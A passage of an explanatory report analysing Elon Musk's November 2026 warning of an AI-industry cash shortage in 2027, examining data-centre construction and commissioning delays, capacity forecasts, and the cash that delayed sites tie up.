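# Elon Musk's warning of an AI industry cash shortage in 2027

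## What Musk said, and when

On 21 November 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, wrote on the social network X that the companies building artificial intelligence would run badly short of money in 2027. "The cash shortage is also going to be nuts next year," he wrote. AI companies pay for chips and buildings long before they bring in any income, and Musk worried about what a longer wait would do to the companies' finances.

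Faisal's *Elon Musk Warns the AI Industry Faces a Massive Cash Crunch* (2026) reproduced the post's wording. Most of the outlets that reported the post are small, but there is little doubt about its content or date. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk warns AI boom may face 'hundreds of billions'* (2026) appeared at 7:59 on Sunday morning in India, which was 9:29 on Saturday evening in New York. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, released a matching summary, which the business newspaper National Business Daily carried later on Sunday (每日经济新闻's *马斯克：AI行业明年可能面临严重资金短缺* (2026)). Chinese reports date the post 22 November because it was already Sunday in China.

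Musk made three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Getting this much computing equipment powered, cooled and running dependably is extremely hard.
- The industry will be short of cash in 2027.
- If the delays between paying for equipment and earning from it add up to even a few months across the industry, companies will need hundreds of billions of dollars more for working capital alone.

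He then asked where that money would come from, and stopped.

The claim about delays is a conditional calculation that anyone can check if they know how much equipment companies have paid for and how late it is. A company that needs another $5 billion isn't short of cash if its bank lends it the money, so Musk's forecast of a shortage also assumes that lenders, shareholders and suppliers won't cover the extra need. His only support for that assumption was his closing question.

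His word "cumulative" is also a little ambiguous. He presumably meant that delays at successive stages (the grid connection, the cooling, the testing) add up to a few months at a typical site. If he meant a few months in total across all the world's data centres, the delay at each one would be negligible.

### How an AI data centre makes money

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Its owner either rents the chips to companies that develop AI models, often under contracts lasting years, or uses them to run its own AI products and charges for those. The owner has to pay for the building and most of its contents before the chips start running and bring in any income.

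After delivery, computing equipment must go through commissioning before customers start paying for it. This means powering, cooling, connecting and testing the installed equipment until customers can rely on it. According to the news agency Cailian Press (财联社) in *算力疯狂扩产埋隐患？* (2026), if construction, installation or testing overruns, the company has to keep funding the project without the revenue it had counted on, even if demand for computing stays strong.

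The industry measures the size of large data centres by the electricity they can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from its operations minus its capital expenditure. When it turns negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep building. This can happen even to very rich companies. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had just reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion as its spending on data centres and chips surged.

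Musk used the term "working capital" loosely. In accounting, it means short-term assets minus short-term liabilities, or roughly a firm's cash, inventory and unpaid customer invoices minus the bills it will soon have to pay. A shop that buys coats in August and sells them in November needs working capital to get through the autumn. Chips that will run for years are capital expenditure rather than inventory, even while they sit idle waiting for a power connection. Musk evidently meant the money a company needs to cover the time between paying for something and earning revenue from it. That is a sensible concern, but readers won't find that amount under "working capital" in a company's accounts.

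How much a delay hurts depends a lot on who owns the chips. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Neoclouds are specialist companies that buy AI chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rent out access to them. Osmonbekov explains that companies like Google and Meta can rely on other income while they build, whereas a neocloud depends entirely on customers' demand for computing. If its borrowing costs rise or its customers cut back, it struggles to repay its debts. A late start also makes repayment harder, because the neocloud has already borrowed the money but isn't yet collecting rent.

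### The exchange with François Chollet

Musk was replying to François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks. 东方财富网's *马斯克最新警告：AI行业明年或面临数千亿美元的资金短缺* (2026), a story from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, reports that Chollet had been writing about whether to invest. He told his readers that either they believed the AI build-out was over, AI was a passing craze and demand for computing had peaked, or they were looking at a rare chance to buy.

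Chollet favoured buying. He pointed to rising prices for GPU time, memory-chip output that customers had booked for years ahead, and high profit margins on running AI models. His post also showed chipmakers' shares trading at low prices relative to the profits investors expected, according to a Zhitong Finance story in 金融界's *马斯克再发警告：AI公司明年将面临"疯狂现金短缺* (2026).

Musk did not dispute any of this. Faisal goes further and has him agreeing that demand is strong, but in the post Musk simply left demand alone and changed the subject to getting the machines running. (Faisal also credits Musk with the estimate of profit margins, which both The Paper and CCTV attribute to Chollet.)

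Chollet's choice was between weak demand and a bargain, but Musk described a way for companies to get into trouble even if demand holds up. A company can have signed customers, good chips and a high expected margin, and still run out of money in the months before the chips start earning. Chollet's evidence doesn't rule that out. One would expect prices for GPU time to rise if customers want more computing than the industry can supply, and equipment that has been delivered but doesn't work yet adds nothing to supply. So some of the scarcity that Chollet took as good news for investors could be a result of the delays that worried Musk, though neither man offered figures on how much.

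### The fall in share prices

Chollet could talk about a chance to buy because technology shares had just had a very bad week. News reports said the main American indices had fallen 10% from their highs, which traders call a correction. The reported drop can be checked against the indices' closing levels.

| Index | 4 Nov | 13 Nov | 20 Nov | Fall in the week to 20 Nov | Fall since 4 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
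| S&P 500 | 7,688.62 | 7,561.67 | 6,910.39 | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 53,356.12 | 52,347.55 | 48,147.33 | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 25,736.52 | 25,136.27 | 22,617.73 | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The levels for 20 November come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), and those for the Friday before from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). The 4 November levels are the next day's closes plus that day's point losses, both from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026).

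The report is clearly right about the S&P 500. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, says the index set its record close on 6 October, and it ended 20 November more than 10% below even its 4 November level. The Dow is closer to the 10% threshold for a correction. The claim is right if the Dow's high was at least about 0.3% above its 4 November close, and Lichtenberg and Xinhua both say it was in correction. The Nasdaq, which gives the most weight to technology companies, lost about a tenth of its value in five trading days.

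On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after Democratic victories in the midterm elections made investors fear tighter restrictions on building data centres. Shares fell again in the week before Musk's post. The fall on Thursday 19 November followed expectations that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates again in December, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) reported. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose 17% on its first day on the stock market and fell 8.5% on its second. On Friday Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's GPUs, dropped 14% after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting, leaving it more than 40% below its October peak. CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, lost 12%.

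Some of what frightened investors overlaps with what Musk wrote about the next day. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters list of reasons for Friday's selling that includes slower data-centre expansion and higher borrowing costs, both of which hurt a company with idle equipment. But the fall is weak evidence for a cash shortage. A lower share price takes no money out of a company's bank account. It mainly reduces what the company can raise by selling new shares, and it may make lenders nervous. Accounting questions at Nvidia and the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November, don't directly affect how fast anyone can commission a data centre. Many people on Wall Street also thought the selling was mostly driven by mood. Chris Larkin, the head of trading at the broker E*Trade, told Lichtenberg that only five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had become bear markets, meaning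 falls of 20% or more.

Asian markets did even worse. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, Taiwan's chipmaker-heavy stock market fell 5.65% on Friday, completing its steepest weekly drop since October 1997. On Saturday, the day of Musk's post, Taiwan's financial regulator said it would limit short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. 金融界 compared the move with steps American regulators took in 2008. A headline on Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal, describes the rule as a ban on short sales below the previous day's closing price.

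American markets were closed when Musk posted, so he can't have caused any of the week's losses. His post did no obvious harm afterwards either. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reports that the following week was Wall Street's strongest in more than a year, despite wild price swings. Those of Chollet's readers who had bought the market as a whole had reason to be pleased. The rebound doesn't settle whether Musk's forecast was right, because the forecast concerned companies' cash in 2027.

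### The two earlier warnings

The post was the third in a series that Musk began in the summer. On 29 August he warned that there would be equipment nobody could switch on. He estimated that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power by 2027. On 25 October, as Osmonbekov reported, he wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial income outside AI data centres, and that more than 200 neoclouds could fail or merge as a result.

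In November Musk linked the two problems. Late equipment raises the amount of money a company needs, and reluctant lenders reduce the amount it can get. A company can survive either problem alone. It can wait out a delay if its bank is patient, and it can go without new loans for a while if its machines are already earning money. Together, the two problems would produce the shortage he predicted. Musk has a stake in the matter, since SpaceX borrows heavily for AI chips.

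### What Musk left out

Musk showed no calculation and cited no source. Estimating "hundreds of billions" would require at least the value of the equipment that companies have paid for but can't yet use, the length of the delay, and the share of the cost that existing loans or customers' advance payments already cover. Of these, he gave only a rough length for the delay, "a few months". He also didn't say whether the sum was the most the industry would need at any one moment or a total for the year, which could be very different.

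The outlets that covered Musk supplied their own statistics. In a story carried by 东方财富网, The Paper called his concern well founded and listed figures for AI spending and borrowing. 财联社 and Faisal added forecasts of electricity use. These figures show that the industry is spending so much that a few months could plausibly be very expensive. They don't measure how much equipment is idle, or for how long, so they can't confirm Musk's sum.

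Musk's post was about the whole industry and named no company. IBTimes UK's *'Cash Shortage Is Also Going to Be Nuts'* (2026) set it beside a statement by Oracle, a link Musk did not make in the post. Oracle had been facing questions about its finances and was insisting at the time that it had the money to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

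## Why equipment that has been paid for starts earning late

Chips are among the last things to go into a data centre. Before they can run, the site needs permits, a building, a power supply, transformers, cooling and a network. If the chips arrive on time but any one of those is late, the owner has paid for chips that earn nothing until it is ready.

A data centre can be late without leaving chips idle. Much of the alarming news about delays in 2026 concerned projects that hadn't yet cleared their land, and few companies pay for chips that early. Delays are stronger evidence for Musk's warning when they happen after the chips have been paid for.

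### From bare land to a working building

A developer first needs permission to build. According to the consultancy Deloitte, permits take months to years, and an environmental impact statement still takes more than two years. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes local hearings at which residents object to the noise and water use, and argue over who should pay to upgrade the grid. Construction has to wait for permission, but the developer can apply for a grid connection in the meantime. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) points out that many developers apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site.

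The grid connection is often the slowest step. Fortune (2025) reported that a three-year wait is normal in most of the US. In the top markets the wait is more than four years, according to figures from the property firm JLL in Latitude Media. Dominion Energy, the utility for the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that some connections there would take as long as seven years. The main reason is a shortage of transmission lines and substations, which carry power from the generators to the customers, rather than a lack of power stations (S&P Global, 2026). The grid is also expanding by only 2% a year, while data centres' power demand is growing by 19%, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026).

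Developers can put up a building while they wait for a grid connection, so they sometimes finish one before it can get power. Fortune found data centres standing empty for this reason in Santa Clara, California. One belongs to Digital Realty, which applied to build it in 2019, and another to Stack Infrastructure. Both companies lease space to tenants who bring their own chips, so the idle assets were mostly property rather than computing equipment.

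The alternative is to build a gas-fired power station on site. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) says many developers intend these plants as a stopgap until the grid connection arrives. 财联社 reported that Musk told the G20 summit on 1 September that Google and Anthropic rent computing from SpaceX because it built its own generation. But gas turbines are also scarce, and Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) says manufacturers' order books are full three years out. A developer who gives up on the grid today and orders a large turbine may not save any time.

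Power then passes through transformers, which change its voltage, and switchgear, which lets crews cut off a faulty circuit. Builders can finish everything else without this equipment, but the developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that "if the gear isn't onsite, you're not energizing." Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* puts the average wait for a generation step-up transformer at more than three years. Those transformers raise the voltage of power leaving a generator, so the figure matters most for sites with their own power stations. Manufacturers are expanding, and Rystad Energy expects them to add nearly twice as much capacity a year by 2028 as they did in 2025.

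Construction takes 18 to 24 months once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months, citing the data firm Sightline Climate. Much of the work can be done in parallel if there are enough workers, but often there aren't. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of data-centre respondents named the shortage of skilled labour as their top challenge.

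Cooling has become a much bigger job. S&P Global says AI racks (cabinets of servers) can have 40 times the power density of traditional ones, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Fans can't remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid past the chips, and chillers, which are essentially enormous refrigerators, cool the liquid again. Crews can install the chillers while electricians work on the power supply, but the racks need both before they can run at full load.

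Finally technicians connect the racks to power, pipes and a very large number of network cables. Companies publish little about how long this takes. The fastest well-known case is one of Musk's own. In October 2024, Nvidia announced that his company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had started training on its Colossus cluster in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived. The whole project took 122 days, whereas Nvidia said that systems of this size usually take many months or years. (xAI had the advantage of starting with an existing factory building.)

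Because so many of these jobs overlap, the slowest one sets the opening date. Delivering the chips a month early doesn't help if the transformers are two months late. Late chips can also hold up a building. JLL found that about 57% of projects in 2025 had construction delays of three months or more, largely because chips and other computing equipment were in short supply. Those delays are also expensive, but they aren't the problem Musk described.

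### Powered but not ready for customers

Once the power is on, the owner still has to show that the machines work. Engineers run the chips at full load to find the weak ones, check the cables, and then try a job that uses the whole cluster. The customer usually runs its own acceptance tests before it starts paying.

The best public figures on failures are getting old. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described a 54-day period of training on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs. Unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Most involved the GPUs or their memory, and 35 involved network switches and cables. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a single failure can stop all of them, and training then has to restart from the last saved copy. At the same rate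 per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

Meta's cluster still did useful training more than 90% of the time. Its engineers had automated most of the recovery from failures. A new cluster is likely to do worse at first, because weak parts tend to fail early and nobody has yet found all the badly connected cables. If a cooling pump fails or air gets into a cooling pipe, the chips slow down or switch themselves off to avoid damage. Speakers at an S&P Global webinar warned that an unsteady power supply is dangerous too, because interrupted training runs are hard to save.

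How much repairs delay income depends on how the customer uses the cluster. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs far fewer chips working together than training does, so a failed server stops only one copy of the model. An owner with inference customers can therefore start earning from part of a cluster while engineers repair the rest. A customer who has rented the whole cluster for training, however, may refuse to pay until all of it works.

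This testing may well be as hard as Musk says, but nobody publishes industry-wide figures on how many weeks it takes, so outsiders can't check whether it's getting slower.

### Where the 15 gigawatts came from

In his warning of 29 August, Musk cited a "consensus estimate" that companies wouldn't be able to switch on about 15 GW of the AI computing equipment made in 2027 before the end of that year. He added that finding power was only part of the difficulty, because companies also had to build out the transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, chillers and networks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reproduced the post.

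Three days later the claim had changed slightly, from equipment that isn't running for whatever reason to a lack of electricity. The summary of his G20 speech that Musk shared, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026), refers to "at least a 15 gigawatt shortfall of power". The August wording is closer to the estimate he was using.

华尔街见闻's *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线* gives the ranges behind that estimate but doesn't name the forecaster. Factories would make 45–50 GW of AI chips in 2027, while data centre capacity to power and run them would grow by 28–40 GW, with a midpoint of about 33 GW. Subtracting 33 GW from the middle of the chip range leaves a gap of about 15 GW. Musk left out a lot of uncertainty, since the ends of the ranges give a gap of anywhere from 5 to 22 GW.

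Nearly all of the gap is in North America. The forecaster expected 33–35 GW of the chips to go there, compared with 17–23 GW of new capacity. Elsewhere, chips and capacity roughly balance.

Some equipment would still not be fully installed at the end of 2027 even if every project ran to plan. Suppose factories make 30 GW of chips evenly over a year and installation normally takes four months. Chips that left the factory after the end of August would then not be fully installed by 31 December. They make up a third of the year's output, or 10 GW. The same calculation works for other installation times and for 47.5 GW, the midpoint of 华尔街见闻's range.

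| Normal installation time | Unfinished at year end if factories make 30 GW | Unfinished at year end if factories make 47.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 GW | 4.0 GW |
| 2 months | 5.0 GW | 7.9 GW |
| 4 months | 10.0 GW | 15.8 GW |
| 6 months | 15.0 GW | 23.8 GW |

If installation takes four months, equipment still being installed on a normal schedule would account for all of Musk's 15 GW, at least as he worded the claim.

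The forecaster's subtraction is more worrying than Musk's wording. Some of the capacity that opens in early 2027 will go to chips made in late 2026, so subtracting the capacity opened in 2027 from the chips made in 2027 gives the growth in unfinished equipment over the year, not the amount left at the end.

Some of that growth is normal too, because production is rising. Musk told the G20 that chip output was growing by 40–50% a year, which would put 2026 production at about 33 GW. With a four-month installation time, about 11 GW would be unfinished at the end of 2026 and about 16 GW a year later. Normal growth would therefore account for 5 GW of the estimated 14.5 GW. The other 9.5 GW or so, nearly two and a half months of chip production, would come from abnormal delays.

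Two and a half months is close to the "few months" that Musk assumed in November, so his two claims are consistent with each other. But the result depends heavily on how much capacity opens. The extra delay would be about three weeks if 40 GW opens and nearly four months if 28 GW does. The subtraction also leaves out owners who switch off old chips to make room for new ones.

### How much capacity will open in 2027

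Goldman Sachs counted 36.3 GW of new US data centre capacity due in 2027, after 13.6 GW in 2026. Only 8.5 GW opened in 2025. Historically, about 72% of data centres due within the next four quarters have opened on time, and Goldman expects that share to fall to about 60% for the coming year and 50% over two years.

Goldman's figures don't support the conclusion that only about 18 GW will open in 2027. It forecasts a total of about 95 GW by the end of 2027, and its figures for power demand imply that the US had about 44 GW at the end of 2025. Reaching that total would require nearly all of the 13.6 GW and 36.3 GW to open. Goldman calls these amounts "scheduled", but it may already have reduced them to account for delays.

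SynMax, a company that monitors building sites by satellite, is much more pessimistic. According to Business Report, SynMax found that, of the 37 GW of US capacity due in 2027, no land had been cleared at sites for 20 GW by 4 August 2026. That left those sites less than 17 months until the end of 2027, and Goldman estimates that construction normally takes at least 18. SynMax expects a figure in the low 20s. 财联社 reported that JPMorgan, also using satellite images, found that more than 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not started construction.

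Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, make the most confident forecast. In *Datacenters 2027*, they expect about 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027, roughly as much as the world had built up to 2024. They were responding to the investor Brad Gerstner, who thought about 25 GW was more likely. They complain that he based his estimate only on a "hunch".

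| Forecast | Area | New capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | US | 36.3 GW |
| SynMax, in Business Report | US | low 20s of GW |
| Musk's "consensus", in 华尔街见闻 | North America | 17–23 GW |
| Musk's "consensus", in 华尔街见闻 | World | 28–40 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World | about 50 GW |

These forecasts aren't fully comparable, since Musk's consensus covers only AI data centres. Still, if SemiAnalysis is right, there will be room for nearly every chip made in 2027, and the 15 GW gap disappears. Any estimate of how much equipment will sit idle therefore depends on which forecast it uses.

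Forecasts of electricity use provide a rough check on forecasts of new data-centre capacity. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to 财联社. That would raise their average draw from 55 GW to about 108 GW. If data centres use 70% of their capacity, as Goldman assumes, the increase requires about 76 GW of new capacity over five years, or 15 GW a year. SemiAnalysis expects more than three times that in 2027 alone, so both forecasts can be right only if construction falls sharply afterwards.

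Cautious forecasts have recently been too low, so the more cautious agency is not necessarily right. In June 2025, S&P Global's research arm, 451 Research, forecast that US data centres would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of that year. S&P Global (2026) put the actual amount at about 64.4 GW.

### Blocked and cancelled projects

Local opposition is stopping far more data centres than before. Heatmap Pro, which tracks energy projects, counted at least 25 US projects that developers cancelled because of it in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Another tracker, Data Center Watch, found that opponents and other obstacles blocked or delayed about $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to 财联社. S&P Global reports at least $156 billion for all of 2025. A count of 47 large projects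 delayed, cancelled or blocked also appears in InternetUA (2026) and elsewhere, without dates or a method.

The analytics firm Orennia estimated that the results of the November midterm elections had put another 191 GW of planned US capacity at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

These numbers have little to do with idle chips in 2027, though they look terrible for the industry. Orennia's 191 GW is about four times the power needed by all the AI chips likely to be made that year, so most of it must still be only planned. Developers announce far more than they build. Business Report puts proposed US projects still looking for power at roughly 600 GW, and Rystad Energy thinks over half of the announced pipeline won't exist by 2035. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 came to just 4.7 GW. Business Report adds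 that a project is much safer once it breaks ground, because the developer has usually secured workers, equipment and money by then.

Opposition causes the problem Musk described only when a company has already bought chips for a site that then loses its permit. The company would have to put the chips somewhere else, and there isn't much space. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that 1.4% of data-centre capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026.

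### Sites that ran late, and sites that didn't

Sightline Climate found that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late, as Latitude Media reported. In Goldman's historical record, 28% missed their dates. The two firms don't count in exactly the same way, but there is no sign here that 2025 was unusual. Sightline expected 2026 to be worse, with 30–50% of large projects late, because developers had planned the 2025 sites before the shortages of labour and equipment began. In February, up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction.

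Some companies have had to admit delays to their shareholders. On its earnings call in November 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for that year by $100–200 million, to about $5.1 billion, because an outside developer was late in finishing a data centre that customers were waiting to use.

SynMax has tried to measure this kind of slippage at 11 listed companies by comparing satellite images with the opening dates in their earnings guidance and in an industry database. It estimates that current delays will cost them a little over $3 billion by the end of 2027. At the rate SynMax uses for hyperscalers, $3.5 million per megawatt each quarter, 860 megawatts would bring in that much in one quarter. Some of the companies are landlords, who earn much less per megawatt, so the capacity running late could be several times larger, though still much less than 15 GW. But SynMax thinks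 most of the damage is yet to come. According to Index.vn, whose main example is a site for Oracle, SynMax used satellite data to identify 40% of the largest US projects as at risk of delay.

SemiAnalysis looked at similar evidence and came away optimistic. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified 40 campuses with more than 24 GW between them, all due in 2027 and all at an advanced stage of construction. Most were more than half finished, with the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. These are the very items Musk expected to hold everyone up. As examples of giant sites that developers have managed to build, they name Amazon's in Indiana and the one that QTS built for Microsoft in Georgia, and they say many such sites are on time. They don't pretend it's easy. Workers fail to turn up and suppliers deliver late, but they say their forecast allows for that. (SemiAnalysis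 sells this data to investors, as does SynMax, and neither has an obvious reason to prefer a gloomy answer or a cheerful one.)

SemiAnalysis also suspects that the shortage could soon move from buildings to chips, particularly memory. But according to SynMax, Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia was racing to secure power, land and buildings, not chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, many data centres will be waiting for chips in 2027, and far fewer machines will sit idle than Musk feared.

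The best argument against Musk's estimate is his own company. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX now plans to open about 13 GW in 2027 and had 3.6 GW under construction by early November. They believe the plan is possible and have already identified sites for more than 9 GW. The consensus that Musk cited is that only about 20 GW will open in all of North America that year. If he is right about both numbers, and SpaceX builds all its capacity in North America, every other company on the continent will open only about 7 GW combined.

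## How much cash a delay absorbs

Musk showed no calculation for his "hundreds of billions", so the totals below are this report's own estimates. The prices come from companies and analysts, and assumptions are marked.

A company's reported working capital is a poor measure of how much cash a delay absorbs, because it can move in the wrong direction. If a company pays $27 billion in cash for chips, which are long-lived assets, its working capital falls by $27 billion on the day it pays, whether the chips start running next week or next year. An advance payment from a customer makes the company safer, but if the service is due within a year, working capital doesn't change, because the company gains cash and an equal obligation to deliver.

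### Two ways to count the money

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a month on data centres, and each month's purchases take a year to start earning. At any time it has $12 billion in equipment that doesn't yet earn anything. If the wait grows to 15 months and the company keeps spending at the same rate, that becomes $15 billion. The extra $3 billion is the capital that the delay has tied up:

> Extra tied-up capital = monthly spending × months of delay

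Faisal estimates AI capital spending in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion, or about $83 billion a month. At that rate, an industry-wide delay of three months would tie up another $250 billion, which would make Musk right about a cash shortage.

The other way is to count only the income that fails to arrive on time:

> Delayed receipts = annual spending × yearly net cash yield × delay in years

The net cash yield is the cash that equipment brings in each year, after running costs but before interest, as a share of the equipment's cost. At a 30% yield, a three-month delay on $1 trillion of equipment holds back $75 billion.

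The right sum depends on how the company pays for its next data centre. A company that builds from its own funds has already spent the money and didn't expect it back on opening day, so a delay costs it only the income. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in this position, since they pay for data centres out of operating cash.

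Other companies build with short-term loans and count on replacing them with cheaper long-term debt once the site works. The bank is then repaid and can lend the same money for the next site. If the site is late, the loan stays unpaid, so the company must find the entire cost of the next site elsewhere or wait. The neocloud Nebius has a similar loan, a 364-day one from Citi, which Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes as a bridge to longer borrowing. *Neoclouds Stack* says neoclouds are now stuck trying to replace such loans. That hold-up came from the bond market rather than a late building, but either way the bank can't lend the money again until it is repaid.

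If every site is three months late both this year and next, tied-up capital rises by $250 billion once and then stays there, while delayed receipts come to $75 billion for each year's equipment. Tied-up capital is therefore the right test if Musk meant the most cash the industry would need at one moment, and delayed receipts if he meant a total for the year.

### What a gigawatt costs

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference in Berlin on 21 October that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $50 billion. The estimate includes the site, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026).

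In October, the research firm Bernstein added up the component costs and reached a lower estimate of $39.5 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, 财联社 reported. About $26.8 billion of that buys 3,557 racks of computing equipment at $7.52 million each. The other $12.7 billion pays for land and buildings ($4.5 billion), power equipment ($3.2 billion), cooling ($1.8 billion) and other mechanical and electrical work ($3.2 billion). The cheapest option in Bernstein's comparison is OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, at $34.6 billion.

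These estimates change quickly. In June, Bernstein put the Vera Rubin site at $47.3 billion, 华尔街见闻 reported. Over the next four months, Bernstein cut that figure by nearly $8 billion, largely because it lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage.

The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatt refers to server power or total facility power. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The second figure is lower because cooling and other overheads use some of the facility's electricity, so a facility with a one-gigawatt supply holds less than a gigawatt of servers.

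*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of the neocloud IREN's project for Microsoft at $43–45 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power that reaches the computing equipment), including $29 billion for Dell's GPU servers. Bank of America's estimates are higher, at $49 billion for data centres in general and about $57 billion for sites focused on AI.

The calculations below use Bernstein's figure of $39.5 billion because it separates the cost of the computing equipment from the cost of the site. At Huang's price, each figure for the capital tied up in a single site would be about a quarter larger.

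### What a gigawatt earns

Huang assumed in Berlin that a one-gigawatt data centre brings in $40 billion a year, so opening three months late would cost its owner $10 billion in revenue. *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (中国证券报, 2026) quotes him saying that such a sum would make anybody anxious. He had an incentive to present a large figure because he was introducing a product that shortens installation.

Some customers do pay the $40 billion rate, but few owners of large sites will be able to charge it for long. Cape Fear Advisors compared neocloud prices by contract length. CoreWeave told investors it was charging about $40 million per megawatt ($40 billion per gigawatt) for contracts of three to six months. Customers who commit for five years pay much less.

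The table applies these prices to Bernstein's site. Bernstein assumes that the whole facility draws 1.15 watts for every watt that reaches the IT equipment, so a one-gigawatt site has about 870 megawatts of IT power. Running costs are set at $2 billion a year. Bernstein puts electricity at $1.3 billion, using a rather high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the other $0.7 billion is an allowance for maintenance, taxes, insurance and staff. (Bernstein thinks even the largest sites need only eight to ten employees. That sounds low, but wages would be a small part of the bill even if it were a hundred times too low.)

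| Contract | Revenue per IT megawatt a year | Revenue of a 1 GW site a year | Net cash yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7m | $8.4bn | 16% |
| Average of the neocloud Nscale's contracts | $13.45m | $11.7bn | 25% |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7m | $15.8–16.3bn | 35–36% |
| IREN's recent three-year contracts | over $20m | over $17bn | over 39% |
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40m | about $35bn | about 83% |

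The yields are rough because the contracts cover different chips and the table uses the same building cost for all of them. CoreWeave also doesn't disclose whether it divides by IT power or by something larger. Still, 30% looks like a fair middle value for equipment on long contracts. HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17–18 million per megawatt a year, partly because they rent to many smaller customers. That is a yield of a little over 30% if HSBC means IT power, so the same value suits them too.

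On the five-year contracts in the table, a three-month delay holds back $2.1 billion to $4.1 billion of revenue per gigawatt, rather than Huang's $10 billion.

### One site, six months late

Suppose a company has spent $39.5 billion on a one-gigawatt site that was due to open on 1 January 2027. The power is on and the racks are in place, but the site keeps failing the customer's tests because of faults in the cooling and the network. The customer starts paying on 1 July, at the average price in Nscale's contracts.

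Over those six months, the company misses $5.85 billion of revenue. It also uses less of the electricity it reserved, but utilities often charge for reserved capacity even when it goes unused. If the company still pays half its normal electricity bill, it saves about $0.3 billion. Its other running costs continue, so on 1 July it has about $5.5 billion less cash than planned.

The $5.5 billion already includes all the revenue the company missed. If the company sold long-term bonds to pay for the site, it owes the interest whether or not the site opens on time, and it would have paid that interest out of the missed revenue. Adding the interest to the $5.5 billion would therefore count the same money twice. Only the interest on emergency borrowing is an additional cost. If the company borrows the missing money as it needs it, at 9% a year, that adds about $0.1 billion.

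A delay is much worse for a company that planned to reuse its lenders' money. Suppose a short-term loan covers the whole $39.5 billion, and a long-term loan was due to replace it on 1 January so that the short-term lender could finance a second site. (Lenders rarely cover everything, but assuming they do simplifies the sum.) If the long-term lender waits until July, the second site is short $39.5 billion for six months.

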